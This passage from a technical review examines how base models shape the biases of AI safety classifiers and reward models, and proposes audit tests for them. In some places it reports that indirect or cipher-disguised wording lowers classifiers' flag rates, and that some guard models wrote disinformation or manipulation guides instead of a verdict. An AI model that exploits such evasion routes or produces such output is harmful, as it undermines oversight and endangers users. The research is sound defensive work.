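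Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.10 and Llama gives it 0.40. The log ratio is log 4, or 1.39, and the average probability is 0.25, so the score is 0.35. If Gemma gives a stray piece of computer code a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the log ratio is log 1,000, or 6.91, about five times as large as for "Freedom". But the average probability is about 0.0000005, so the score is about 100,000 times smaller. Swapping the two models would change only the sign of each score.

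To check that the score can detect a known change, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they used the training format to compare the copy with the original, those ten words ranked in the top ten.

Of the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in the comparison between the two models, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion weights) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). This consistency makes it unlikely that one unusual pretraining run caused the difference, which would otherwise be a real possibility because reward models can vary a lot between runs on the same kind of data.

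The gap between the two words mostly widened as the models grew. This may be because larger models put more probability on one word, which by itself can raise the weighted score, rather than because they have stronger values. All 21 comparisons also used the same question.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both for two passes through the same data with the same LoRA settings, so any difference in the results should come from the base models or from how each responded to those settings.

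The first pair of models was trained on Skywork, a set of about 77,000 human preference comparisons, and the researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The preference data moved both models towards a common ranking. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

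Repeated examples can't explain why the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through the 9,578 training steps. At 16 comparisons per step, the models had seen about 51,000 comparisons by then and were still well short of finishing their first pass through the data. They went on to see thousands of new comparisons, but the gap changed little.

The researchers also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, using a separate collection called Unified Feedback. More data left a smaller final gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed to be needed to nearly close it. The source of the data made little difference. However, the number of labels needed depends on the base model. A third model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

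The training method may matter too. A large gap remained between public Gemma and Llama reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method keeps the base model's output layer and adds a penalty to maintain the model's ability to generate text. This may also preserve the base model's bias, but nobody has trained the same models on the same data without the penalty to test that.

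Christian and colleagues do not report repeating these runs with other fine-tuning seeds, so we don't know how much the final gaps vary from seed to seed. The general pattern is better supported than the figure of 100,000, because it agrees with the results from the public models and the log probabilities. The paper also cites concurrent work on chatbots by Murthy and others, in which gaps between base models were widest at the start of training and narrowed without closing.

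### From values to harm verdicts

Several things limit what these results imply for safety classifiers. The questions allow only one-word answers, although the 2025 paper reports similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens. The controlled training used models with only two or three billion weights. Most importantly, the question of whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, and few of the preference comparisons are likely to have addressed it. The same limit applied to the cognitive biases in the OLMo and T5 experiment.

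Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence on harm in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on nearly 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments to detect toxic language. For each of 50 terms that name social groups, they measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments containing the term. They also measured how negatively the untuned model described each group by having it complete sentences about people in the group and rating how negative the 20 most likely words were.

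The two measures had a correlation of 0.59. Terms with bad associations on the web also appear more often in comments that people labelled toxic, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the classifier inherited its bias from RoBERTa. When Steed and colleagues accounted for this, the labels seemed to matter more. An increase of one standard deviation in the untuned model's negative associations went with a 3.7% increase in false positives, while a 10% increase in the proportion of toxic mentions went with a 6.3% increase. One standard deviation and 10% are not on the same scale, so the comparison is only a rough guide to which source matters more.

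The researchers got clearer results by removing each source in turn. When they deleted every comment that mentioned the terms, the classifier could not learn about them from labels, but its bias across the terms still correlated at 0.93 with the original classifier's. A model of the same design with no pretraining, fine-tuned on the same reduced data, correlated at only 0.09. Pretraining was therefore enough to produce the bias. The labels were also enough, since a model without pretraining learned much the same bias from even a few labelled mentions.

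Finding a bias in the untuned model therefore doesn't rule out the labels as another source. In this case both had the same bias, so correcting only one would have left most of it in place.

### A proposed test for safety classifiers

The comparison that Christian and colleagues made for reward models can be adapted to safety classifiers. Researchers would record the untuned base model's verdicts on a set of off-distribution prompts, fine-tune the model, and check whether those verdicts predict the new classifier's mistakes. No published study appears to have done this prompt by prompt for a safety classifier.

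To look for a bias carried over from the untuned model, researchers can compare its verdicts with the classifier's separately on harmless and harmful prompts, which controls for the correct answer. Among harmless prompts, they check whether the classifier raises more false alarms on those the untuned model flagged. Among harmful prompts, they check whether it misses more of those the untuned model passed. Overall agreement is not enough evidence, because two models that are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, if the untuned model is right on 70% of prompts and the classifier on 90%, with unrelated mistakes, they would still agree on 66%.

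Some prompts mislead almost every model, so the test needs another control. If the untuned model and the classifier both wrongly flag a chemistry teacher's question, the question's wording may be responsible. Researchers can distinguish this from inheritance by repeating the test with two base models fine-tuned on the same labels. The next table shows invented results for harmless prompts.

| Untuned verdicts | False alarms, classifier built on A | False alarms, classifier built on B |
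|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B flags | 5% | 5% |
| Only A flags | 25% | 10% |
| Only B flags | 10% | 25% |
| Both flag | 40% | 40% |

On prompts that only untuned A flags, the classifier built on A has a false alarm rate 20 points higher than on prompts that neither untuned model flags. The classifier built on B has no connection to A, but its false alarm rate is also 5 points higher on these prompts, so those 5 points probably reflect the prompts themselves. The other 15 points are associated with sharing a base model and are the evidence of inheritance. With 100 such prompts, the margin of error on the 15 points would be about 10 points, so a test set needs several hundred prompts on which the untuned models disagree.

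The same table can show a bias passed on through the labels. If a model from A's family had labelled the training data, both classifiers might have a false alarm rate of 25% on the prompts that only A flags. Repeating the experiment with a second label set, as in cross-tuning, would show whether this pattern disappears.

When scores are available as well as verdicts, researchers can instead fit

log-odds of a flag = a + g × (untuned score of own base) + d × (untuned score of the other base)

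to each classifier, again separately for harmless and harmful prompts. They should put the untuned scores on a common scale and use several fine-tuning seeds per base model. Inheritance would make g larger than d. The comparison should use the average over both classifiers, because if untuned A simply follows the wording of prompts more closely than untuned B, its scores might predict the mistakes of both classifiers better.

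### Getting usable verdicts from an untuned model

An untuned model doesn't give a safety verdict by default, so researchers have to ask for one. If the base model is instruction-tuned, they can describe the harm policy, ask whether the prompt is safe, and compare the log probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". The wording of the request can affect the answer. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven vision-language models on 15 wordings of the same safety question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings. Averaging over several wordings reduces this noise.

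A base model that has only been pretrained may need solved examples before it answers in the right form, and those examples can bias its answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model saw four examples and then judged whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. A set weighted towards "yes" raised its acceptance rate to about 82% on both test collections, 27 and 16 points above the average for more balanced sets. Researchers should therefore use equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and try several sets.

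Some untuned models may be unable to do the task. Alderete and colleagues tested their two base models with 400 million weights before fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". Balanced accuracy was 51.5% for the encoder and 48.0% for the decoder, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The untuned decoder flagged 29% of harmless prompts that look harmful and 25% of toxic ones, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to harm. Larger models did better without fine-tuning. In *SecureBreak* (2026), the untuned Mistral 7B was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% after fine-tuning. In Alderete and colleagues' tests, an instruction-tuned model with eight billion weights reached 77% to 79% without fine-tuning.

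A base model with low accuracy can still have a bias, since it can be consistently wrong about certain topics. Correlating its scores across different wordings of the question helps check for this. If the ranking of prompts changes completely with the wording, the base model's verdicts are mostly noise, and their failure to predict the classifier's mistakes would not show that the base model had no influence.

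### What similar tests have found

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, ran a test of this kind on facts. For relations that language models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, they replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. The answer for every place in Europe might become "crab", and for every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places and tested them on the rest, without stating the rule. A model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect put Munich in Asia, so the researchers could translate each mistake back into what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

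The researchers compared these mistakes with two rankings of possible answers from the untuned model. The model gave one when asked directly, and the other came from a linear probe, the type of simple classifier that Fomin trained on hidden states. The researchers credited a ranking with explaining a mistake if the wrong answer was among its top three, and they split the credit when several explanations fitted. As a baseline, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among the test items, which keeps any general tendency to give certain answers but breaks the link to particular items.

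| Source of the top three answers | Share of mistakes explained | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, asked directly | 11.5% | 7.3% |
| Probe on the untuned model's hidden state | 21.5% | 8.8% |

The untuned model's answers predict some of the later mistakes, but only 4 points more than the baseline, compared with nearly 13 points more for the probe. An untuned model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to what fine-tuning will draw out of it. If the same is true of judgments of harm, a test that uses only prompted verdicts could miss much of the base model's influence.

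Most of the mistakes had no match in either ranking. Results from image classifiers are another reason not to expect close agreement. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) found that untuned and fine-tuned versions of the same model often gave different predictions on both familiar and shifted data.

Some mistakes come almost entirely from the labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes judges that have to find where a recorded task went wrong, using data in which a visible boundary in each record nearly always revealed the answer. Judges fine-tuned on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers extended the records so that the boundary moved, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points for judges built on Qwen3 8B and by 98 to 99 points for judges built on Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the base model still seems to have affected the size of the drop. Judges without fine-tuning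 lost at most 9 points and had not followed the boundary in the original records. The untuned model's verdicts should therefore not predict the classifier's mistakes in a case like this, which makes it a good check on the proposed test.

### What the hidden state already contains

Probes can show what information about harm a base model has before fine-tuning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained them on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a computer process. The probes' AUC on kinds of prompt absent from the training data was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier that used only the text's words or letters. The pretrained models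 therefore represent something about harm beyond vocabulary.

The untuned base models also represent whether a prompt sounds harmful. On a different collection of prompts, the same probes flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of those that sound harmful but aren't. This resembles the toy base model whose hidden state contains both intent and vocabulary.

Later training seems to preserve much of this information. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned chatbot and a reasoning model, both trained further from the same base. The direction in the hidden state that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. A rotation of 30 degrees leaves about 87% of the separation along the original direction, which is often enough for the probe to keep working.

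How a model acts on this information can change more. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined a direction in the hidden state that researchers can add or remove to make a model refuse or comply. It found that the pretrained model's direction was very different from the one in its instruction-tuned successors and generally couldn't be used to control their refusals. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) also concludes that instruction tuning changes a model's outward behaviour more than its underlying representations. A probe on an untuned model's hidden state is therefore probably a better guide to a later classifier than the untuned model's refusals are.

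### Training only the last layer

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much a safety classifier can rely on a model's existing processing. In 2025, they trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons and half of which were harmless. The classifiers that needed the least extra computation were probes on a large Claude model. The team made others by retraining between one and 16 of the model's final layers, and fully trained models of several sizes for comparison. The test prompts included requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data, and 2,500 attacks that people had used successfully against other classifiers.

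Retraining a single layer of the large model worked nearly as well as retraining all of it, and about as well as fully training a model a quarter of the size. Retraining more layers brought no clear gain. The best probes performed better than a fully trained model that takes about 2% as much compute to run as the large model, but worse than one that takes about 9%. A simpler probe, which averaged the hidden state over the whole prompt, did worse than even the smallest model, probably because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt has little effect on the average. The information was available in every case, but performance also depended on how the classifier read it.

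On data like the training set, the partly retrained classifiers had a much higher loss than fully trained smaller models that did equally well on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that starting from a larger model helped with unfamiliar prompts in a way that the familiar data didn't reveal. A developer who chose a base model by validation loss alone might have rejected the larger one and missed this benefit.

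This experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone supplied the useful features, because the large model had already been trained as a helpful and harmless assistant, and that training may have sharpened its representation of dangerous requests. The team also did not test attacks designed against these classifiers.

The labels still determine how a classifier uses the features. For example, Anthropic's written policy treated teaching the model a new cipher as restricted content, because people can use ciphers to hide dangerous requests. If a different policy treated the same request as a harmless puzzle, a probe on the same hidden state could learn to allow it.

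Researchers can add this to the proposed test by training probes on untuned A and untuned B with the same harm labels, then checking whether the fully fine-tuned A classifier's mistakes match A's probe more closely than B's. Because both probes use the same labels, any extra match with A's probe would have to come from A's hidden state. Given Mehri and Schütze's results, this version seems more likely than prompted verdicts to detect a leaning that the untuned model never expresses.

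## Auditing a safety classifier from start to finish

An audit should find out which of a safety classifier's verdicts depend on its base model, and whether those verdicts are mistakes. A developer who can retrain the classifier can test both directly. Customers and outside researchers usually have only the released model, so they can find mistakes but can rarely trace them to the base model.

### With access to training

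A developer can carry out the audit in this order:

1. Decide what the audit is for, such as approving a new base model, and how many changed verdicts would be acceptable.
2. Record each base model's exact version and any earlier safety training, and note who or what produced the labels.
3. Fine-tune every base model on the same labels with several seeds, and check that validation accuracy is about equal.
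4. Set all thresholds by the same rule, for example to flag 1% of harmless validation prompts.
5. Run the classifiers on prompts that the labels do not settle.
6. Measure disagreement between classifiers with different base models and subtract the noise floor, first overall and then for each topic.
7. Ask people to label the contested prompts and a random sample of the others.
8. Check whether the untuned base models already differed on the contested topics.

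In this invented example, a company has one set of labels and three candidate base models, A, B and C. It fine-tunes each model with five seeds, and all 15 classifiers have a validation accuracy of about 95%. On 1,000 off-distribution prompts, the 30 pairs of classifiers with the same base model disagree on an average of 4% of prompts, and the 75 pairs with different base models disagree on an average of 15%.

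The noise floor is therefore 4%, and changing the base model adds 11 points, so the base share is 11/15, or 73%. This did not show up in the validation scores. When two classifiers disagree on a prompt, one of them must be wrong, so the average error rate on the new prompts is at least 7.5%, up from 5%.

The excess also gives a minimum for the number of prompts affected. When three base models split over a prompt, one differs from the other two, so at most two of the three possible pairings conflict. An average excess of 11% therefore requires a split on at least 0.11 / (2/3), or 16.5%, of the prompts. That is about 165 of the 1,000, and they are not spread evenly:

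| Topic (250 prompts each) | Same base model | Different base models | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Weapons | 3% | 8% | 5 points |
| Medicine | 4% | 11% | 7 points |
| Threats and abuse | 6% | 35% | 29 points |

Three people then label the 110 or so prompts about threats and abuse on which the base models disagree. All three agree that 72 are harmless, mostly requests from victims who quote what someone wrote to them. Classifiers built on C usually flag 68 of the 72, while those built on A and B usually pass them.

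C might give higher scores to everything from the new source. To check, the company resets every threshold using harmless prompts from that source. If the excess falls from 11 points to 2, a different threshold would solve most of the problem. If it falls only to 9, C must rank these prompts differently, and the comparison with untuned C becomes worthwhile.

### How far the result reaches

The company can use a bootstrap to put a margin of error on the excess. For each prompt, it subtracts the share of same-base pairs that conflict from the share of different-base pairs that conflict. The average of these 1,000 differences is the excess. The company then resamples the prompts 10,000 times, as in the Multi-Bootstrap, and recalculates the average each time. With these figures, the middle 95% of the averages would run from about 9.5 to 12.5 points. If some prompts are rewordings of one request,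 the company should resample them as a group. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this with repeated verdicts on a single item in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*

This interval covers other prompts of the same kind. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on one particular test from accuracy on all the questions the test represents, because each needs its own estimate of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to averages, a regression model that also estimates how hard each item is and how much variance comes from each source.

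The company should also resample the five seeds within each base model. A resampled set will often contain the same classifier twice, and the calculation should leave out pairs that match a classifier with its own copy. These pairs always have zero disagreement, so counting them would lower the noise floor from 4% to about 3.2% and inflate the excess.

Neither kind of resampling accounts for the small number of base models. If A and B disagreed on 5% of the prompts and C disagreed with each of them on 20%, the average would still be 15%, but without C the excess would be only 1 point.

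The company can be confident that these three base models don't all behave alike. There are 126,126 ways to divide 15 classifiers into three groups of five, so if the base model made no difference, the true grouping would have only a 1 in 126,126 chance of giving the largest excess. But three base models are too few to show much about base models in general. If the effects of base models follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The experiment is a good reason to avoid C, but it gives little reason to expect a base share of 73% with three other base models, or even with another pretraining run of C.

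### Adding runs to measure the effect of the labels

To compare the effect of new labels with that of a new base model, the company could also fine-tune A, B and C on a second label set, again with five seeds each. This would make the experiment cross-tuning, with 30 classifiers forming 435 pairs. The results in this table are also invented.

| What differs within the pair | Number of pairs | Disagreement |
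|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 60 | 4% |
| Labels | 75 | 9% |
| Base model | 150 | 15% |
| Labels and base model | 150 | 18% |

New labels add 5 points to the 4% noise floor, and a new base model adds 11. Changing both gives 18%, lower than the 20% expected if the two effects were additive. The difference suggests that the effects interact, so the company should test any relabelling on the base model it plans to deploy.

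With a small budget, eight classifiers can cover two base models, two label sets and two seeds. They form four pairs that differ only in seed, eight that share labels but not a base model, eight that share a base model but not labels, and eight that share neither. That is probably enough to detect effects as large as those in the table, but not to find rules that appear with only a few seeds. A company that has already settled its labels could instead use the eight runs to compare four base models. Training a probe on each base model's hidden state first, as Fomin did, takes even less compute, and full fine-tuning is then worth doing only if the probes disagree.

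### With only the released classifier

Outside auditors can't change the base model or the labels, so they have to compare the classifier with others that developers have already released:

1. Find out exactly which model is under test, what base model it started from and where its labels came from.
2. Run every prompt several times and count how often the verdict changes.
3. Choose other classifiers for comparison, ideally one with the same labels and one with the same base model.
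4. Test them all on newly written prompts, at matched false positive rates where the classifiers provide scores.
5. Compare their verdicts by topic and ask people to label the contested prompts.

The second step matters most for judges that generate text. Weng and colleagues asked general chat models to judge records of AI agents' actions, repeating each request three times at the least random setting. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 6.8% of repeated verdicts conflicted. When they reworded the written policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts. Nearly all of that change was ordinary noise, but without the repeats, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the judge most sensitive to wording.

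Classifiers that share labels are easier to find than one might expect. The two larger PolyGuard classifiers from Kumar and colleagues let outsiders compare base models without training anything, although one version per base model is too few to measure the noise floor. Classifiers with unrelated names can also share training data. The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was trained on 1,055,192 responses from PolyGuard's dataset, so the labels may explain any agreement between it and PolyGuard. It helps to compare the classifiers' mistakes as well as their accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

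Comparing classifiers that have the same base model but different labels shows how much released models can differ for reasons other than the base model. The *TRACE* benchmark compared 18 released classifiers on 1,993 prompts and 5,000 chatbot outputs, each with reasoning and a final response. Classifiers built on Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than those of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The table gives F1 scores for five of the classifiers.

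| Safety classifier | Base model family | Training examples | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen3 | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Llama 3.1 | 514,617 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 | not published | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 | 10,500 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |

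Alibaba built both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard from Qwen3 8B. Their scores on prompts are almost equal, but YuFeng-XGuard is 8.5 points ahead on reasoning. *TRACE* suggests that YuFeng-XGuard's larger training set may be responsible, but calls the evidence "suggestive rather than causal" because data quality, labelling and fine-tuning may differ too. The two Llama 3.1 classifiers are 13 to 15 points apart. Differences within a family can therefore be as large as many differences between families, so an auditor can't attribute a gap of this size to the base model.

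The Qwen-based classifiers had other advantages. Each was trained on at least 200,000 examples, far more than WildGuard or ShieldGemma. Some were also trained on data from the sources of the test prompts. *TRACE* took its unsafe prompts from the S-Eval dataset and its safe ones from WildChat. Octopus, a classifier built on Qwen2.5, was trained on S-Eval, and PolyGuard's training data includes WildChat conversations.

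One of the three models whose votes set the correct labels was a Qwen model, which may have favoured classifiers built on Qwen. Which chatbot wrote the texts seems to matter less. Two of the four chatbots were Qwen3 models and two were Gemma models, but Qwen3Guard 8B scored about the same on both, with 75.6% on the Qwen3 reasoning and 76.1% on the Gemma reasoning.

### Disagreement over what counts as harm

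Two classifiers may disagree because their developers wrote different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that WildGuard's verdicts fit the labels in one public test set, Aegis, but are too strict for another, from OpenAI. The Qwen team found more inconsistency over prompts than over responses. They suspect that some datasets allow a borderline prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others flag it.

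The team responded by adding a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. They split the training data in half and trained classifiers on each half, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make some strict and others lenient. They then used the classifiers trained on each half to label the other half, and labeled a text "controversial" if the strict and lenient classifiers disagreed on it. Users can choose a strict mode, which counts these texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

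| Qwen3Guard 8B, F1 score on prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Average over seven test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so neither the base model nor the labels can explain the gaps of 12 to 15 points. An auditor who found such gaps between two different classifiers might blame the base model. The published average is 90.0 because the team chose the better mode separately for each test set. A company has to choose one mode in advance, and with either one the average is slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard's Qwen2.5 version.

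The label marks texts whose verdict changed with the mix of training examples. It is a useful warning, but it doesn't replace human review, since people may still agree about many of these texts.

Giving every judge the same written policy may not remove the disagreement. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including three trained specifically for safety, and found that they mostly kept applying their existing standard of harm when the written definition differed from it. Weng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, four general chat models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Their sample had an unusually large share of ambiguous cases, which probably raised these figures. Their two policies also covered the same risks, so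 the two studies' results may also differ because a judge's strictness is easier to change than what it classifies as harmful.

Some of the disagreement disappears when the definitions of a harmful response match. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard with GPT-5.2 as judges of chatbot responses. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of responses to direct harmful requests, but on only 62.1% of responses from longer attempts to break down a chatbot's refusals. The 62.1% figure counts a response as harmful only if the chatbot fully complied. Agreement rose to 77.9% when partial help also counted as harmful. An auditor should try such alternative definitions before looking for a cause in the base models.

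### What the audit report should state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version and size |
| Earlier training | Whether the base model was only pretrained, instruction-tuned or already a safety classifier |
| Labels | The written policy, the source of the texts, and the people or models that marked them |
| Seeds | The number for each base model, and any runs left out |
| Operating point | The threshold or mode, and the false positive rate on each source of harmless prompts |
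| Disagreement | The noise floor and the excess for each topic, with the share of prompts flagged |
| Human review | How many contested prompts people labelled, how often they agreed, and how often the classifier was wrong |

A model's name is not enough to identify it. *TRACE* lists an eight-billion-parameter PolyGuard built on Qwen2.5, which had the highest score of any classifier on prompts, 91.2%. But Kumar and colleagues describe a seven-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5 and an eight-billion-parameter version built on Ministral. If *TRACE* tested the Ministral version, its best result on prompts came from a different model family than the one it lists.

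The labels can also carry preferences from another model family. For much of PolyGuard's data, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labeled the texts, and a large Llama model helped resolve their disagreements. A version built on Qwen2.5 may therefore have learned some of its judgments from Llama models. The auditor should also report whether they checked the training data for test items. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that none of the 29,325 items in PolyGuard's test set appears in the training set.

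A classifier can do much worse on some topics than its average score suggests. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset unrelated to PolyGuard, released classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.715 on hate speech under Instagram's rules but 0.273 on people misrepresenting their identity. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six general chat models to rate requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The models rated 0% to 7% of requests about violence and other overt harms as safe, compared with 13% to 81% of requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance.

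The share of prompts flagged belongs in the report because agreement can be high when a judge nearly always gives the same answer. In the regulated fields, Gemma 3 gave the same verdict on whether a response was a refusal in 99.9% of comparisons between languages, but its agreement corrected for chance was zero because almost none of the responses were refusals. F1 can mislead too. On *TRACE* prompts that attackers had disguised with a cipher or similar encoding, both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.3%, which is what they would get by flagging every prompt. That score is therefore not a good reason to choose ShieldGemma over PolyGuard, which scored 4.6%.

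### Findings that should stop deployment

No study has established how much dependence on the base model is too much, so the limit has to be based on the consequences of a wrong verdict. In the invented case, the company shouldn't deploy the classifier built on C, because it flags dozens of victims' requests that people unanimously consider harmless, while the classifiers built on A and B reach better verdicts from the same labels. A classifier that misses a serious harm at the planned operating point shouldn't be deployed, even if the classifiers built on every other base model miss it too.

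The company should also delay deployment if classifiers trained from the same base model on the same labels disagree more often than its limit allows. Retraining alone could then change the verdicts, and choosing another base model might not help.

Before deploying a classifier that generates text, a company should also check that its software blocks any output that isn't a valid verdict. Young found that Nemotron Safety Guard and Granite Guardian sometimes wrote disinformation articles or guides to manipulating people instead of labelling a prompt.

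If the human labellers also disagree about the contested prompts, the company should clarify its policy. If new thresholds remove most of the excess, it should change the operating point. In either case, it should then repeat the test.

### Findings that should stop the publication of a safety score

A safety judge's raw flag rate is a biased estimate of how often a chatbot produces harmful responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a sample with human labels:

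corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. In the earlier example, two judges flagged 10% and 4% of the same chatbot's responses. If the first has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, its corrected rate is 5.9%. If the second has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, its corrected rate is 5.1%. In that case, most of the original gap came from differences in the judges' sensitivity and specificity. The margin of error has to include sampling error from both the chatbot's responses and the human-labelled sample.

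The correction fails when the judge is poor. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. At a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Some judges come close to guessing on responses to attacks, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found no consistent connection between a single judge's scores and human assessments. A researcher shouldn't publish a score if the confidence interval for J includes zero.

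Comparing chatbots requires a separate estimate of J for each one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one judge to mark two chatbots' answers to biology questions. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In biology, using the same correction for both could lead researchers to conclude with high confidence that the less accurate chatbot was better. If J clearly differs between chatbots, researchers should label enough responses from each to correct its score separately.

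Researchers should also repeat the comparison with a second judge that has about the same validation accuracy but is built on a different base model. If a different chatbot comes out safer under the second judge, even after correction, they shouldn't publish a ranking. They can publish both sets of results, along with the human labels for the responses the two judges classified differently.

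## Reducing unwanted influence from the base model

If an audit finds that a classifier wrongly flags requests from victims of threats because of its base model, the developer should correct that tendency without weakening the base model's influence in general. Classifiers also rely on their base models to recognize harms that the labels don't cover.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to check conversations against business rules, such as a ban on offering discounts, and left out the usual categories of harm. The model's F1 score on WildGuard's test set still rose from 41.0 to 68.0, compared with 79.6 after training on ordinary harm labels. Part of the gain may come from practice at giving a verdict in the right form. But the business rules contain little about what is harmful, so most of the trained model's knowledge of harm must come from the base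 model.

### Labels that separate confused cues

When a classifier confuses two cues, as with intent and vocabulary in the toy collection, developers can correct it by adding examples in which the cues point to different labels. Karne tested this remedy on the related confusion between what users ask for and how plainly they state their aim.

A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97 sets, and the other judged that they did in all 100. The chatbot Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne then tested four safety classifiers, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

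| Safety classifier | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, of those the chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

The last column matters most in practice because flagging a request adds little protection if the chatbot would refuse it anyway. Indirect wording lowers the flag rate of all four classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges texts against a written policy.

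Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's hidden state directly, by measuring its average shift from indirect to blunt versions of requests and adding that shift while the classifier processed other indirect requests. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was the same. A random shift of the same size had no effect, while a shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm.

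Labels may cause part of this reliance. Only 14 of the 647 benchmark requests were indirect in their original form, and if training sets are similar, they contain few examples of indirectly worded harm. The experiments don't include the classifiers' untuned base models, so they can't show how much of the reliance existed before fine-tuning.

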